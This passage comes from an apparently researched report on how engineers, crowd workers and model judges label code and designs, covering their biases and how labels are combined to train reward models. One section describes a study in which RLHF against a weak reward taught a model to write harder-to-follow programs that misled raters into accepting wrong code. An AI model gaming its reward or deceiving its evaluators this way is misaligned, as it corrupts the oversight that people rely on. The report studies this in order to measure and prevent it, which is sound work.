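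The best argument for edits, which doesn't depend on these numbers, is that they can produce correct labels even when designers disagree about the best fix. Wu and colleagues describe a checkout page on which the total cost is hard to find. One designer might highlight it in colour, and another might move it to an emptier part of the page. If a developer asks which fix is better, the designers will disagree. But when each fix is paired with the original page, both labels can be correct, and a model can learn that either fix is an improvement.

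### How much designers' tastes differ

Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025), in *DesignPref*, asked twenty designers, each with at least a year of professional experience, to compare the same 600 pairs of mobile app screens. Two designers chose the same screen 62.4% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.25. Agreement would be roughly the same if every pair of screens had split the group 15 to 5. A majority label would then misreport the preference of a quarter of the designers on every pair.

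Agreement was highest for forms, at 72%, and lowest for screens such as logins and media players, at 54% to 57%. The researchers asked 13 of the designers to explain their choices on 106 pairs that had split the group almost evenly. Some liked calm screens with few options, while others found them underpowered and wanted more features visible. They also disagreed about dark and light backgrounds, and about whether large images add warmth or get in the way.

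Part of the disagreement may simply be haste. Designers spent about 90 minutes on 600 pairs, or nine seconds each.

The researchers then trained a separate model for each designer on 360 of that designer's choices. These personal models correctly predicted their designer's other choices 60.2% of the time, compared with 57.5% for a single model trained on everybody's choices, which had 20 times as much data. Peng and colleagues conclude that design models should learn individual taste. But the gain is small, and copying the choices of another designer picked at random would have been more accurate than either kind of model, since two designers agree 62.4% of the time. The models had not yet learned what the designers have in common, so it is too early to say how much personal models can add.

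### Model judges compared with design experts

Newer studies test whether a model can replace the expert. The most thorough test with product designs, *AI Judges in Design* (Edwards, Tehranchi and colleagues, 2026), used 934 sketches of milk frothers. Two experts with graduate training in a design-related field and three novices trained on examples had rated each sketch from 1 to 6 on creativity, usefulness and other qualities. The model judges received the descriptions and ratings of nine sketches before rating a new one.

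OpenAI's o3 model's creativity ratings differed from the second expert's by an average of 1.08 points, while the first expert's differed by 1.26. The researchers describe this as expert-equivalent performance, but the standard was low, because the two experts agreed so little on creativity (kappa = 0.24) that their ratings can hardly define what an expert would say. The model was also weaker on usefulness, the quality that depends most on whether the product would work.

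A cautious judge who gives everything a middling score can also differ little from other judges on average. *TO-Agents* (2026) found something like this when comparing a model judge with four human reviewers of structural designs. For one set of designs, the most common disagreement was a reviewer giving a 2 and the model giving a 3. A reward model built on such scores would do little to steer a design tool away from poor designs. *Exploring Human and Language Model Alignment in Perceived Design Similarity* (2025) also warns that judges can give matching scores for different reasons.

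Model judges do much better when the task includes a standard to judge against. In *WebVR* (2026), five interface experts decided which of two web pages was closer to a reference video. A model with access to the code and a recording of each page agreed with the experts' consensus on 96% of 50 items. Without a reference, the best model in *Can Vision Language Models Assess Graphic Design Aesthetics?* (2026), GPT-5, reached 73% accuracy, and models that reason at length before answering did no better than others. These models are no longer the strongest, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap. But no model can agree closely with experts in general when the experts disagree with each other.

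### Experts who change their minds

The difficulty may lie partly in what experts know but cannot put into words. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model reproduce individual experts' scores. The experts, three language-technology researchers and six people from the IT industry, scored business proposals rather than software, on six qualities including technical validity, innovativeness and market size. AI systems had generated the proposals from patents. The test set held 438 proposals, and the model was the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which is small by current standards.

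The model imitated some experts better than others. Without any examples, it gave exactly the same score as one expert 34% of the time and as another 2% of the time. After the researchers trained it on a few of each expert's scores, exact agreement ranged from 22% to 46% across the experts.

They also adjusted the model's weights directly, using each expert's professional background and a few examples. Adding the expert's own written criteria made the result worse for seven of the nine experts, by up to 13 percentage points, and better for only one. The experts wrote their criteria after scoring, so some may have described a tidier process than the one they followed. A larger model might also make better use of the same text. Still, the result is a reason to test a written rubric against experts' actual choices before relying on it.

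When experts scored some proposals again about three months later, 37.5% of the scores were the same. The others all changed by one point, more often up than down. That percentage could come from as few as eight scores, so it shows that experts sometimes change their minds but doesn't reliably measure how often.

The model matched experts' scores for innovativeness only 4% of the time, compared with 36% for technical validity. Lin and colleagues attribute such gaps to how subjective each quality is. Subjectivity is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because random guesses on a ten-point scale would be right 10% of the time. A model that does worse than chance is probably scoring consistently too high or too low, and shifting its scores might fix much of the mismatch.

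### Mistakes or different aims

Two experts who disagree about a design may be trying to answer the same question, in which case at least one of them is wrong, or they may want different things from the design and both be right. Lin and colleagues favour the second explanation for business proposals and suggest that models should represent a range of expert views. Schnappinger and colleagues lean towards the first, since their algorithm estimates which label is most likely to be true.

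Their choice suits their question. They define maintainability as the effort that future maintenance will take, so each rating is a forecast that events can prove wrong. But that effort also depends on which changes the software will need. Suppose one engineer wants to split a payment module into five parts and another wants to keep it whole. If the first expects new payment methods every month and the second expects none, they disagree about the business, not about software design.

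| | Mistakes about a shared standard | Different aims |
|---|---|---|
| Label to record | One answer, combined from several raters | Each rater's answer, with the aim behind it |
| Use of more raters | Reduces random error | Shows how common each aim is |
| Treatment of a lone dissenter | Check whether the dissenter saw something the others missed | Keep the answer as a minority view |
| Remedy for low agreement | Better instructions, better raters or an outside check | Put the intended user or purpose in the question |

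A developer who averages two coherent designs may train a model to produce a compromise that nobody wants. But treating every disagreement as a matter of taste will leave plain mistakes in the training data, such as those of the workers who misjudged the brackets.

Asking the same people twice helps to tell the two apart. Suppose that all 20 designers in *DesignPref* had the same taste, and that their disagreements came only from random slips. Each designer would have to slip on about a quarter of the pairs to produce the observed agreement:

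```
agreement = 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625
```

In that case, a designer who saw the same pairs again would repeat the original choice only about 62% of the time. If designers instead had firm but different tastes, they would repeat nearly all their choices. Peng and colleagues did not test this by showing designers the same pairs again, though they noticed that designers sometimes changed an answer while deciding. The test would take about 90 minutes per designer.

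The developer can also state the design's aim and ask the engineers again. If they agree once they know that the company will add a payment method every month, they had been making different assumptions about the company's plans. If they still disagree, the developer needs better evidence about which design is easier to extend, such as how long engineers take to add a payment method to each.

### When users should decide

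A developer who asks whether an interface is pleasant to use wants to know what its users think, and a designer's answer is only a prediction of that. Designers may predict well, but when a fair sample of users has tried two versions and prefers the one that designers dislike, the label should record the users' preference.

Users have to use the interface, though, not just look at it. *PerceptUI* (2026) found that model judges given only screenshots agreed poorly with people's preferences between web pages, partly because some preferences depend on how a page responds or whether it does what the user asked. The same limit applies to the Apple study and to *DesignPref*, where everybody judged still images. When Wu and colleagues asked their designers what other feedback they relied on at work, many mentioned usability studies and measurements of how people use a product. With those methods,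 users provide the evidence and designers work out what to change.

Some professional judgements concern what a client will accept, rather than the designer's or the user's taste. For *Design Anything, Design at Scale* (2026), twelve designers compared sets of finished designs and chose the one they would hand to the client. This question suits professionals because it states the aim and calls for knowledge of what clients accept. A client's decision would still be better evidence of what that client wants.

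Users' votes are poor evidence about anything users cannot notice, such as whether an app's code will be hard to change or whether the app stores their passwords safely. A majority can also outvote people with different needs. If one user in twenty cannot read the text on a coloured button, that button may still beat a legible one by a wide margin. The developer should require both versions to be legible before anyone votes.

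The engineers who work on a piece of software are the users of its internal design. A maintainer of the code base that contains `last_items` should therefore be heard both as an expert and as a user. An outside engineer with more experience may be better at spotting a security flaw, but has less standing to decide whether the team should write one clear line or four plain ones.

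## Biases in engineers' and crowd workers' judgements, and how to test for them

A maintainer who reviews a change to `last_items` can usually see who wrote it and what other reviewers have said about it. This information may affect the verdict even though it has no effect on what the function returns. If it biases many reviewers in the same direction, the labels are systematically biased.

The best test for such a bias keeps the code the same and changes only the factor that should not affect the judgement. Some biases have been tested this way, but for others there are only records of ordinary work, where it is hard to separate the effect of the code from the effect of its author.

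### The author's name

GitHub shows the name and profile picture of anyone who submits a pull request. *Gender differences and bias in open source* (Terrell, Kofink and colleagues, 2017) examined about three million pull requests from 2010 to 2015 whose authors had stated their gender on the social network Google+. Projects merged 78.7% of the women's pull requests and 74.6% of the men's.

The higher rate for women does not rule out bias against them, because they may have submitted better work. The researchers therefore compared authors whose profiles revealed their gender with those whose profiles did not. Among outsiders, who were neither owners nor collaborators of the project, acceptance was 12.0% lower for women whose gender was visible than for women whose gender was not, while the difference for men was 3.8%. Among insiders, who probably knew each other, women's acceptance rate was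 about the same either way.

However, this compares different people rather than the same pull requests with and without names, and someone who uploads a photograph may also have different experience or choose different projects. After the researchers matched pull requests on the characteristics they could measure, outsider men whose gender was visible had an acceptance rate 1.2% higher than comparable women, while men and women whose gender was hidden had about the same rate. That gap is smaller than the 2.0% drop in acceptance rate associated with changing 20 files instead of 10 in the full data. It would distort merge labels far less than the duplicates and silent closures that Peralta and colleagues counted.

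Code authors from different demographic groups also face different amounts of pushback, meaning unnecessary conflict while a reviewer withholds approval. *The Pushback Effects of Race, Ethnicity, Gender, and Age in Code Review* (Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2022) analysed more than two million code reviews at Google from the first half of 2019. The study inferred pushback from the number of review rounds and the time that the reviewer and author spent. A typical case had more than nine rounds, 48 minutes of reviewing and 112 minutes of work by the author.

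| Author | Compared with | Odds ratio for pushback |
|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | 1.21 |
| Black engineers | White engineers | 1.54 |
| Asian engineers | White engineers | 1.42 |
| Hispanic or Latino engineers | White engineers | 1.15 |
| Aged 60 or over | Aged 18 to 24 | More than 3 |

If 5% of men's changes met pushback, an odds ratio of 1.21 would mean about 6% of women's did. A ratio of 3 would raise 5% to about 14%. The ratios account for the size of the change and the author's seniority and time at the company, among other things, but not for the quality of the code. The researchers predicted less pushback for Asian engineers than for White engineers but found more. One explanation they suggest is that engineers who speak English as a second language may need longer to explain their reasons.

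Using the number of review rounds as a ready-made measure of code quality can introduce bias. At Google, this measure would have marked down older engineers' work the most, although the data contain no evidence that their code was worse.

Google has also tried hiding authors' names from code reviewers. In *Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review*, Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues gave 300 engineers a browser extension that did this and collected reports on 5,217 reviews. In ordinary reviews, the reviewer still identified the author 77% of the time, mostly from the part of the code base or the kind of change. In reviews assigned to a randomly chosen engineer certified in the programming language, the reviewer identified the author only 5% of the time. Hiding names did not measurably slow the reviews down. The researchers did not test whether it reduced bias.

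Anonymity works best with raters from outside the project, who also know the least about it. Their lack of knowledge hardly matters for finding bugs, but on design questions a maintainer's knowledge is probably worth more than anonymity.

Few teams could collect enough labels to show that names bias judgements in their own data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 1.2 percentage points, a team would need about 26,000 labels with names and another 26,000 without. Hiding names from the start is much easier. Crowd workers normally compare outputs without names, so this bias comes mainly from engineers' merge decisions and review comments.

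### Human or machine

When raters compare a model's code with an engineer's, knowing which is which may influence their judgement. Researchers can test for this by putting either label on the same code. Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020), in *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, had 37 students review changes attributed to a man, a woman or a machine. The students accepted changes with the machine label less often, but the effect was small. The "machine" was an automated repair tool that predates today's coding models.

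In *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020) tracked reviewers' eyes and found that they behaved differently depending on the stated source of a patch. The participants were more comfortable giving a critical task to a repair tool, so simple distrust of machines doesn't explain the difference.

Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, tested the label's effect with 385 participants, about ten times as many as in Huang and colleagues' study. Participants reviewed a change and accepted or rejected a suggested revision. The revision was right or wrong, the code was simple or complex, and the suggestion was labelled as human or AI. The label made no statistically supported difference to participants' decisions, but they accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. The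 study could still have missed a small effect of the label.

Knowing that a model wrote the code may change how carefully people check it, even when it doesn't change their verdict. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), 28 students checked and repaired code that a model had written. Those who knew its source did better. They also used search tools more often, an average of 4.6 times compared with 2.8, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.078).

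Practitioners describe a large effect. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 people about how they review pull requests written by people and by AI systems. Of these respondents, 78% had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests.

| Share of respondents | Human-authored | AI-authored |
|---|---|---|
| Start with high or very high trust in the code | 52.7% | 15.5% |
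| Most often approve because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Most often approve because they have reasoned through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would block approval over a doubt they cannot settle in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |

These findings are self-reports rather than observed behaviour. Each respondent answered the same questions about both kinds of author, which may have encouraged them to draw a contrast. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, each group saw a different label, so participants had no obvious contrast to draw. The tasks also differ. A reviewer might be suspicious of a whole AI-written pull request and still accept a short suggestion on its merits.

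Lower trust in AI changes can be reasonable. Of the 158 respondents who explained why AI changes are harder to approve, 41% mentioned missing project context and 29% mentioned code that looks right but is wrong. If such faults are more common in AI changes, it makes sense to check those changes more carefully. Lower trust becomes a bias when a rater marks code down without finding a fault. A reward model trained on pairs of one human and one AI answer would then learn to favour whatever distinguishes human code, including habits that have no value.

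Researchers could tell raters that any output may come from a model, without saying which ones do. That would keep source labels out of the comparison and might preserve some of the extra care that the students took, although nobody seems to have tested this instruction.

### What the rater saw earlier

Reviewers on most platforms can read each other's comments. In *Primers or Reminders?* (2020), Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli tested how this affects the next reviewer. They asked 85 developers to review a code change and showed some of them an earlier comment about one bug.

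The comment made no detectable difference when it concerned a type of bug that reviewers look for anyway. When it concerned a type they don't normally consider, reviewers who saw it were more likely to find another bug of that type. Neither comment made them less likely to find other kinds of bug. About 70% of the same developers were prone to availability bias (relying on whatever comes easily to mind) in a separate psychological test, but this did not make their reviews worse.

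A complete review seems to be more of a problem than a single comment. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed programs containing planted faults, with or without a model-written review. Developers who received the model's review accepted most of its points and concentrated on the places it mentioned. They found more minor problems than the others did, but they didn't find a greater number of serious ones or save any time. Perhaps a full review makes developers think someone has already searched the rest of the code.

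The two experiments suggest a test. A data team can plant two unrelated faults in each of 200 programs and show half of the raters a comment about one of them. If those raters find the other fault less often than raters who saw no comment, the comments are narrowing their search, and the team should collect verdicts before showing any comments.

The order of files may also affect reviewers' judgements. *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (2023) studied code reviews for IntelliJ IDEA, a widely used code editor, and found that reviewers left more comments on files higher in the list. The study was observational, so those files may have needed more comments. But fatigue is a plausible cause, and a rater who labels a long change is likely to read its last files less carefully.

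In a preference pair, the corresponding risk is that raters favour whichever version they see first, or whichever is on the left. Jha's model judges often changed their verdicts when the order changed. For people who compare code, the size of the effect seems to be unknown, but it is easy to estimate from ordinary labels if the order is random. Suppose position alone decides a share b of the judgements, always in favour of the version shown first:

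```
share choosing the first version = 0.5 × (1 − b) + b = 0.5 + b / 2

540 of 1,000 raters choose the first version:  b = 2 × (0.54 − 0.50) = 8%
```

With 1,000 judgements, the true value of b could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 14%. If the tidy version of `last_items` always came first, all of these judgements would favour it. If the order were random, half of them would favour each version. Randomising the order turns a systematic bias into random error, but it does not make any single label more accurate.

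### Confident answers

Raters often cannot check everything in an answer, so they may rely on how sure it sounds. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had models write answers with varying assertiveness and asked crowd workers to compare the answers and mark the errors in them. The workers preferred more assertive answers. Assertiveness also skewed how many factual errors they perceived, so asking them to mark errors instead of giving an overall preference did not avoid the bias.

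The answers in that study were ordinary text. Code also comes with explanations, and a confident sentence such as "handles all edge cases" above the tidy function could have the same effect, though nobody has tested this on engineers.

The same uncertainty applies to comments inside the code, which lowered the accuracy of Liu and colleagues' small models. A developer can test raters by moving the documentation from one version to the other:

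```python
def last_items(items, n):
    return items[-n:]

def last_items(items: list, n: int) -> list:
    """Return the last n items of a list."""
    start = len(items) - n
    if start < 0:
        start = 0
    return items[start:]
```

Moving the documentation from one function to the other doesn't change what either function returns, so it shouldn't change raters' answers about which one is correct. Some answers will change anyway, because people are inconsistent. Suppose 10% of answers change when raters see an identical pair again after a month, and 25% change when the documentation has moved. The additional 15 percentage points are a rough measure of the documentation's influence. The test doesn't work when raters are asked which version they would rather maintain, since documentation is a good reason to prefer one.

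### Mistakes that become harder to see

Training a model on raters' judgements can make the raters' bias worse, because a model rewarded for convincing raters may learn to convince them of wrong answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people accepted wrong answers before and after such training.

Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering who knew Python well judged the programs. Each student had up to ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, could write and run tests, and earned up to $9 for a correct verdict. For questions about long texts, 35 people recruited through Upwork had three minutes each. A full set of tests provided the true answers for the programs, and people without a time limit provided them for the texts.

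| Task | What training rewarded | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Questions about texts | A reward model trained on public votes between chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions about texts | A reward model trained on verdicts for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |

The percentages cover questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the before and after figures are comparable. On programs, approval rose by 14.3 percentage points while correctness barely improved. The students' overall error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. A developer who looked only at approval would have concluded that the model had improved at programming.

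The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they built a stand-in for human approval from how students checked programs in a pilot. The students wrote 2.4 simple tests on average, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available. This reward correlated with a student's verdict (0.59) almost as strongly as another student's verdict did (0.63). It imitates a hurried rater well, but the programming result still reflects the effects of training against weak tests as much as those of training against people.

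The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds instead of 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier. After training, the model's programs used fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, which made the logic hard to follow, so the students depended on their tests. The programs also contained fewer of the mistakes that programmers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

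In one example, the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full tests but failed the first test the rater wrote. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full tests but passed every test the rater tried.

When the researchers instead rewarded the model for passing the full set of tests, its programs improved and its mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the cause was the weak reward rather than training in general.

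The evidence on programmers comes from ten people and a 7-billion-parameter model, which is very small by current standards. Nine of the ten made more errors after the model was trained, but the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Wen and colleagues did not compare raters of different skill, and an engineer given an hour would presumably catch more errors. Still, Singh and colleagues independently found that complex code leads people to accept wrong revisions, which makes the explanation more believable.

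A rater's accuracy may therefore change during a project, so a developer should measure it again for each new version of the model, using wrong programs that this version wrote. Bugs that a person inserted by hand are unsuitable because they do not change with the model. The developer can find suitable programs by running a thorough set of tests that the raters never see. About 100 wrong programs per version would be enough to detect a rise as large as the one from 30% to 48%.

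### Raters' beliefs about their own work

AI developers often ask raters whether a tool or a model's critique helped them, but the answers may be very inaccurate. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR had 16 experienced developers complete 246 real tasks in their own mature projects, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

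| Effect of AI on the time a task took | |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the trial | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The measured slowdown concerns tools from early 2025 and is weak evidence about current ones. The gap of 39 percentage points between the developers' estimate and the measurement is more relevant here, because it measures the error in their own judgement. They made this error even though they knew their projects well, and their estimate barely changed after they had worked both with and without AI.

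METR's follow-up of February 2026 leaves it unclear how large AI's effect on developers' speed has become. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, METR warned that selection effects had distorted the results for newly recruited developers and called those results "very weak evidence". Developers who rely on AI may avoid a trial that sometimes forbids it, leaving a sample that is not typical.

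*Vibe Coding* also describes DORA, a 2025 survey in which most developers felt that AI had made them more productive. Activity logs showed that the time spent reviewing those developers' pull requests had risen steeply. Both findings can be true, because developers may write code faster while other people spend longer checking it. A survey of only the developers who wrote the code would have missed the extra review time.

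METR's trial measured speed, not the ability to tell good code from bad, but the developers in Liu and colleagues' study showed a similar lack of self-knowledge when they compared code for security. A randomized test is the remedy in both cases. To find out whether a critique helps raters, an AI developer should give it to a random half of them and compare the two halves on items with known answers, because asking the raters shows only whether they liked it.

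### Where expertise helps

No experiment described here tested the same bias on both engineers and crowd workers, so the effect of expertise has to be inferred from separate studies.

Experts should be less influenced by how an answer looks when they can check its substance. The students who rated code for Wen and colleagues regularly caught common programming mistakes before training removed those mistakes from the model's output. Someone who cannot program could not have caught them. This advantage depends on raters having enough time and on the code being something a person can follow.

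Other biases persist among professionals. The differences by gender, race and age were found among working engineers, although their causes are uncertain. Professional developers focused on the places in the code that a model's review mentioned, and experienced ones misjudged their own speed. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, neither years of development nor years of reviewing predicted how much less a person trusted AI-authored changes. Hiring more senior engineers is therefore unlikely to remove any of these effects, but hiding names and collecting verdicts before discussion might remove some.

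Three possible influences on engineers' comparisons of code are still untested: the order of the two versions, comments in the code, and a confident explanation alongside the code. For crowd workers, the evidence on assertive answers comes from text, not code. A data team can fill most of these gaps for its own raters with the following tests.

| Test | How to run it | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
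| Repeat items | Show each rater some identical pairs again after a few weeks. | Many answers change. This rate is also the baseline for the tests of order and comments. |
| Swap the order | Show some pairs again with the two versions reversed, and randomise the order of all others. | Raters choose the first version much more than half the time, or change their answers more often than on repeat items. |
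| Hide the author | Remove names and any human or AI label from a random half of the items, and ask raters to guess the source. | Approval differs between the halves for some groups of authors. If most guesses are right, the test shows little. |
| Strip comments | Remove the documentation, or move it to the other version, and ask only which version is correct. | Answers change more often than on repeat items. |
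| Seed known faults | Include wrong programs by the current model, which hidden tests have exposed, and some correct ones. | Raters accept more wrong programs with each new version of the model. |

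## Combining labels and training the reward model

A developer who knows how often raters are wrong, and whether they tend to be wrong on the same pairs, can then decide how many labels to buy for each pair. Suppose crowd workers compare two versions of a function, and each worker is right 65% of the time. If they make mistakes independently, a majority vote of 11 workers is as accurate as one expert who is right 85% of the time.

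Now suppose 20% of the pairs are misleading, like the two `last_items` functions, where the better-looking version has the bug. Each worker is right on only 30% of these pairs and about 74% of the rest, so average accuracy is still 65%.

| Workers per pair | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, 20% misleading pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 65% |
| 3 | 72% | 71% |
| 5 | 76% | 74% |
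| 11 | 85% | 78% |
| 101 | Over 99% | 80% |

A very large crowd gets nearly all the ordinary pairs right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so its accuracy cannot rise above 80%. With three or five workers, the two columns are almost the same, so a developer who tried only small panels would probably not notice the problem.

Statisticians express this loss as a number of effective votes, which depends on how strongly raters' errors correlate:

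```
effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation)
```

Here k is the number of raters. The correlation in the example is 0.13, so 11 workers are equivalent to 4.7 independent ones, and a crowd of any size is equivalent to at most 7.4. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine model judges from seven model families, which decided whether one sentence follows from another and did a similar reasoning task. Their errors correlated at 0.33 to 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to only 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes. The best single judge roughly matched or beat the whole panel. Human raters on the same data were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 votes. The judges were models from 2025 or earlier, but a developer who replaces a crowd with several current models should still measure the correlation between their errors first.

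### The break-even price of an expert label

The developers who judged pairs of code for Liu, Nguyen and colleagues took 7.8 minutes per judgement. If crowd workers take as long and earn $15 an hour, a label costs $1.95 and 11 labels cost $21.45. If their errors are independent, those 11 labels are as accurate as one label from an expert who is right 85% of the time. An expert who also takes 7.8 minutes would cost the same as the crowd at $165 an hour. An engineer at $100 an hour would be cheaper than the crowd, while an expert at the $250 an hour that Yasunaga and colleagues paid would be more expensive.

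Crowd workers may be much quicker than that. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a project on simulating human feedback, paid $0.25 per pair of chatbot answers, assuming that each comparison takes one minute. At that price, 11 labels cost $2.75, which buys 99 seconds of the engineer's time at $100 an hour. But crowd workers may not be able to judge code correctly 65% of the time after only one minute.

With misleading pairs, there is no break-even price at equal accuracy, because the crowd never reaches 85%. The developer then has to put a price on mistakes. Suppose each wrong label eventually does $500 of damage:

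```
eleven workers:    21.45 + 0.2188 × 500      = $130.85
one expert:        price + 0.15 × 500        = price + $75.00
break-even price:  130.85 − 75.00            = $55.85
```

At 7.8 minutes per label, $55.85 is about $430 an hour. Buying more or fewer crowd labels would not help, since 11 workers is the cheapest number at this cost of error. The accuracies are all invented for illustration. A developer can replace them with results from seeded items, but will have to guess how much damage a wrong label does.

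### Estimating each rater's accuracy

A majority vote counts every rater equally. The Dawid–Skene method, which Schnappinger and colleagues adapted for their maintainability ratings, estimates how accurate each rater is without knowing the right answers. Weighting review comments by the reviewer's record in a project has a similar aim but relies on past activity instead of the labels.

Suppose several engineers say whether each of many functions has a bug. As with the maintainability ratings, the method alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the engineers' error rates, here starting from the majority answers. For each engineer, it estimates how often they say "bug" when there probably is one and how often they say it when there probably isn't. Each estimated answer is a probability, so a function with a 73% chance of a bug counts as 0.73 of a buggy function and 0.27 of a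 bug-free one.

Keeping two rates for each rater, instead of one overall accuracy, can change the answer. Say that half of the functions have bugs, and that each of three engineers notices half of the bugs and raises a false alarm on 5% of the sound functions. One engineer says "bug" and two say "fine":

```
if there is a bug:   0.5 × 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.0625
if there is none:    0.5 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0226

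probability of a bug = 0.0625 / (0.0625 + 0.0226) = 73%
```

When only one engineer reports a bug, that engineer is probably right, because these engineers often miss bugs but seldom report ones that don't exist. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated raters who also missed things more often than they raised false alarms. With three raters per item, Dawid–Skene recovered 88.1% of the right answers, while a majority vote and a vote weighted by each rater's overall accuracy each recovered 79.4%.

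The calculation multiplies the raters' probabilities together. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that this is valid only if the raters' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. The method fails badly when they are not. Suppose four raters always choose the tidier of two functions, a fifth tests both and chooses the correct one, and the tidier function is correct half the time. The four agree on every pair. Independent raters would have to be nearly perfect to agree that consistently, so the method estimates the four raters' accuracy at close to 100%. The fifth rater agrees with them on only half of the pairs, so this rater's estimated accuracy is 50% and their labels have no influence on the result.

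More elaborate versions do not necessarily solve this. One extension, GLAD, adds a difficulty for each item. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives its formula, in which the chance of a right answer is the sigmoid of the product of the rater's ability and the item's easiness. If two raters both have positive abilities, their chances of being right on an item are therefore both above 50% or both below it. The formula cannot describe a pair that misleads novices but not experts, which is the case that matters here.

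Tests with unreliable majorities support this reasoning. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) reports that consensus-based weights helped less when unreliable workers were common. *REALM* (2026) used real crowd labels for toxic comments on Wikipedia. A model trained on majority votes was right 66.6% of the time, compared with 70.8% for one trained on the unmerged labels. REALM's own method, which estimates workers' reliability while training the model, reached 93.5% on another Wikipedia data set, although half of the workers were barely better than chance. This was close to the 96.3% from training on correct labels. So a poor crowd can still be useful if its errors are varied enough to tell the good workers from the bad.

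When raters share the same errors, the developer needs some answers from outside the crowd, which seeded items can supply. If the method keeps those answers fixed, the four raters who judge by appearance will get half of the seeded items wrong, and their estimated accuracy will fall.

### What errors do to the scores

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, wrong labels distort the gap between two scores. Suppose that careful raters would prefer the plain function 90% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 2.20, but 20% of all labels get flipped at random. The share of labels that favour the plain function becomes

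```
0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.74
```

and the gap shrinks to 1.05. The plain function still has the higher score. Random flips never reverse the order, given enough data, as long as they affect fewer than half of the labels. They do squeeze the large gaps much more than the small ones.

| True preference | True gap | Preference after 20% flips | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 |
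| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79% | 1.35 |

The gap between a disastrous bug and an ordinary one shrinks from 2.4 points to 0.3. For pairs close to 50–50, the developer also needs about 2.8 times as many labels to detect the preference.

A shared bias can reverse the order. If half of the raters always choose the tidy function for its appearance and the other half prefer the plain one 90% of the time, 45% of the labels favour the plain function. The learned gap is −0.20, and collecting more labels from the same mix of raters only makes this wrong estimate more precise. In this example, the order reverses once more than 44% of raters choose by appearance.

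Reward models trained on randomly corrupted labels still perform fairly well on standard tests. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced a growing share of the training labels with random ones and measured accuracy on RewardBench. Accuracy was 80.4% with a quarter of the labels random, 75.7% with half, 72.2% with three quarters and 53.2% with all of them, which is about the level of guessing. The paper also reports that a "systematic shift" in the labels, meaning a shift in how raters used the scale, did almost no harm. This is not evidence that a reward model would stay accurate if its raters shared a preference for bad code.

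Label noise seems to do more harm when answers are optimised against the reward model's scores. *AlpacaFarm* trained reward models with 0%, 17.5%, 25% or 35% of labels flipped, and used each one to pick the best answer from increasingly large sets. Beyond some point, picking from a larger set raises the score without improving the answer, and label noise accounted for most of this effect. A developer who checks only the reward model's accuracy on fixed pairs could therefore underestimate the harm from noisy labels.

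The effect of label errors also depends on which pairs they fall on. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calculates that if a rater perceives every difference in quality at half its size, a 90% preference drops to 75%. The gaps between scores then all halve, so they stay in proportion, and most of the wrong labels fall on pairs of nearly equal quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated this mild kind of noise. About a third of 300,000 labels were wrong, but the researchers still found the same scaling trend as with clean labels, though they suspect that noisy labels require more data.

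Disagreement in real labels may be more than mild noise. Jha found that the majority verdicts of experts and crowd workers differed about equally often whether the two chatbots in a pair were close in quality or far apart. If mild noise explained the disagreement, the verdicts should have differed less often as the gap grew.

### Disagreement that is not error

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in Anthropic's public preference data are noisy. Such figures are hard to interpret because preference data seldom has correct answers to check against, and some of the apparent noise probably reflects differences in taste.

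*Diverging Preferences* examined why raters disagreed in two sets of chatbot answers, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of the pairs where raters had favoured different answers, and recorded one or more causes for each. Errors in the answers, which raters had missed or weighed differently, contributed to 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Length was the most common cause, at 38% and 44%. Formatting and requests with two reasonable readings were also common causes.

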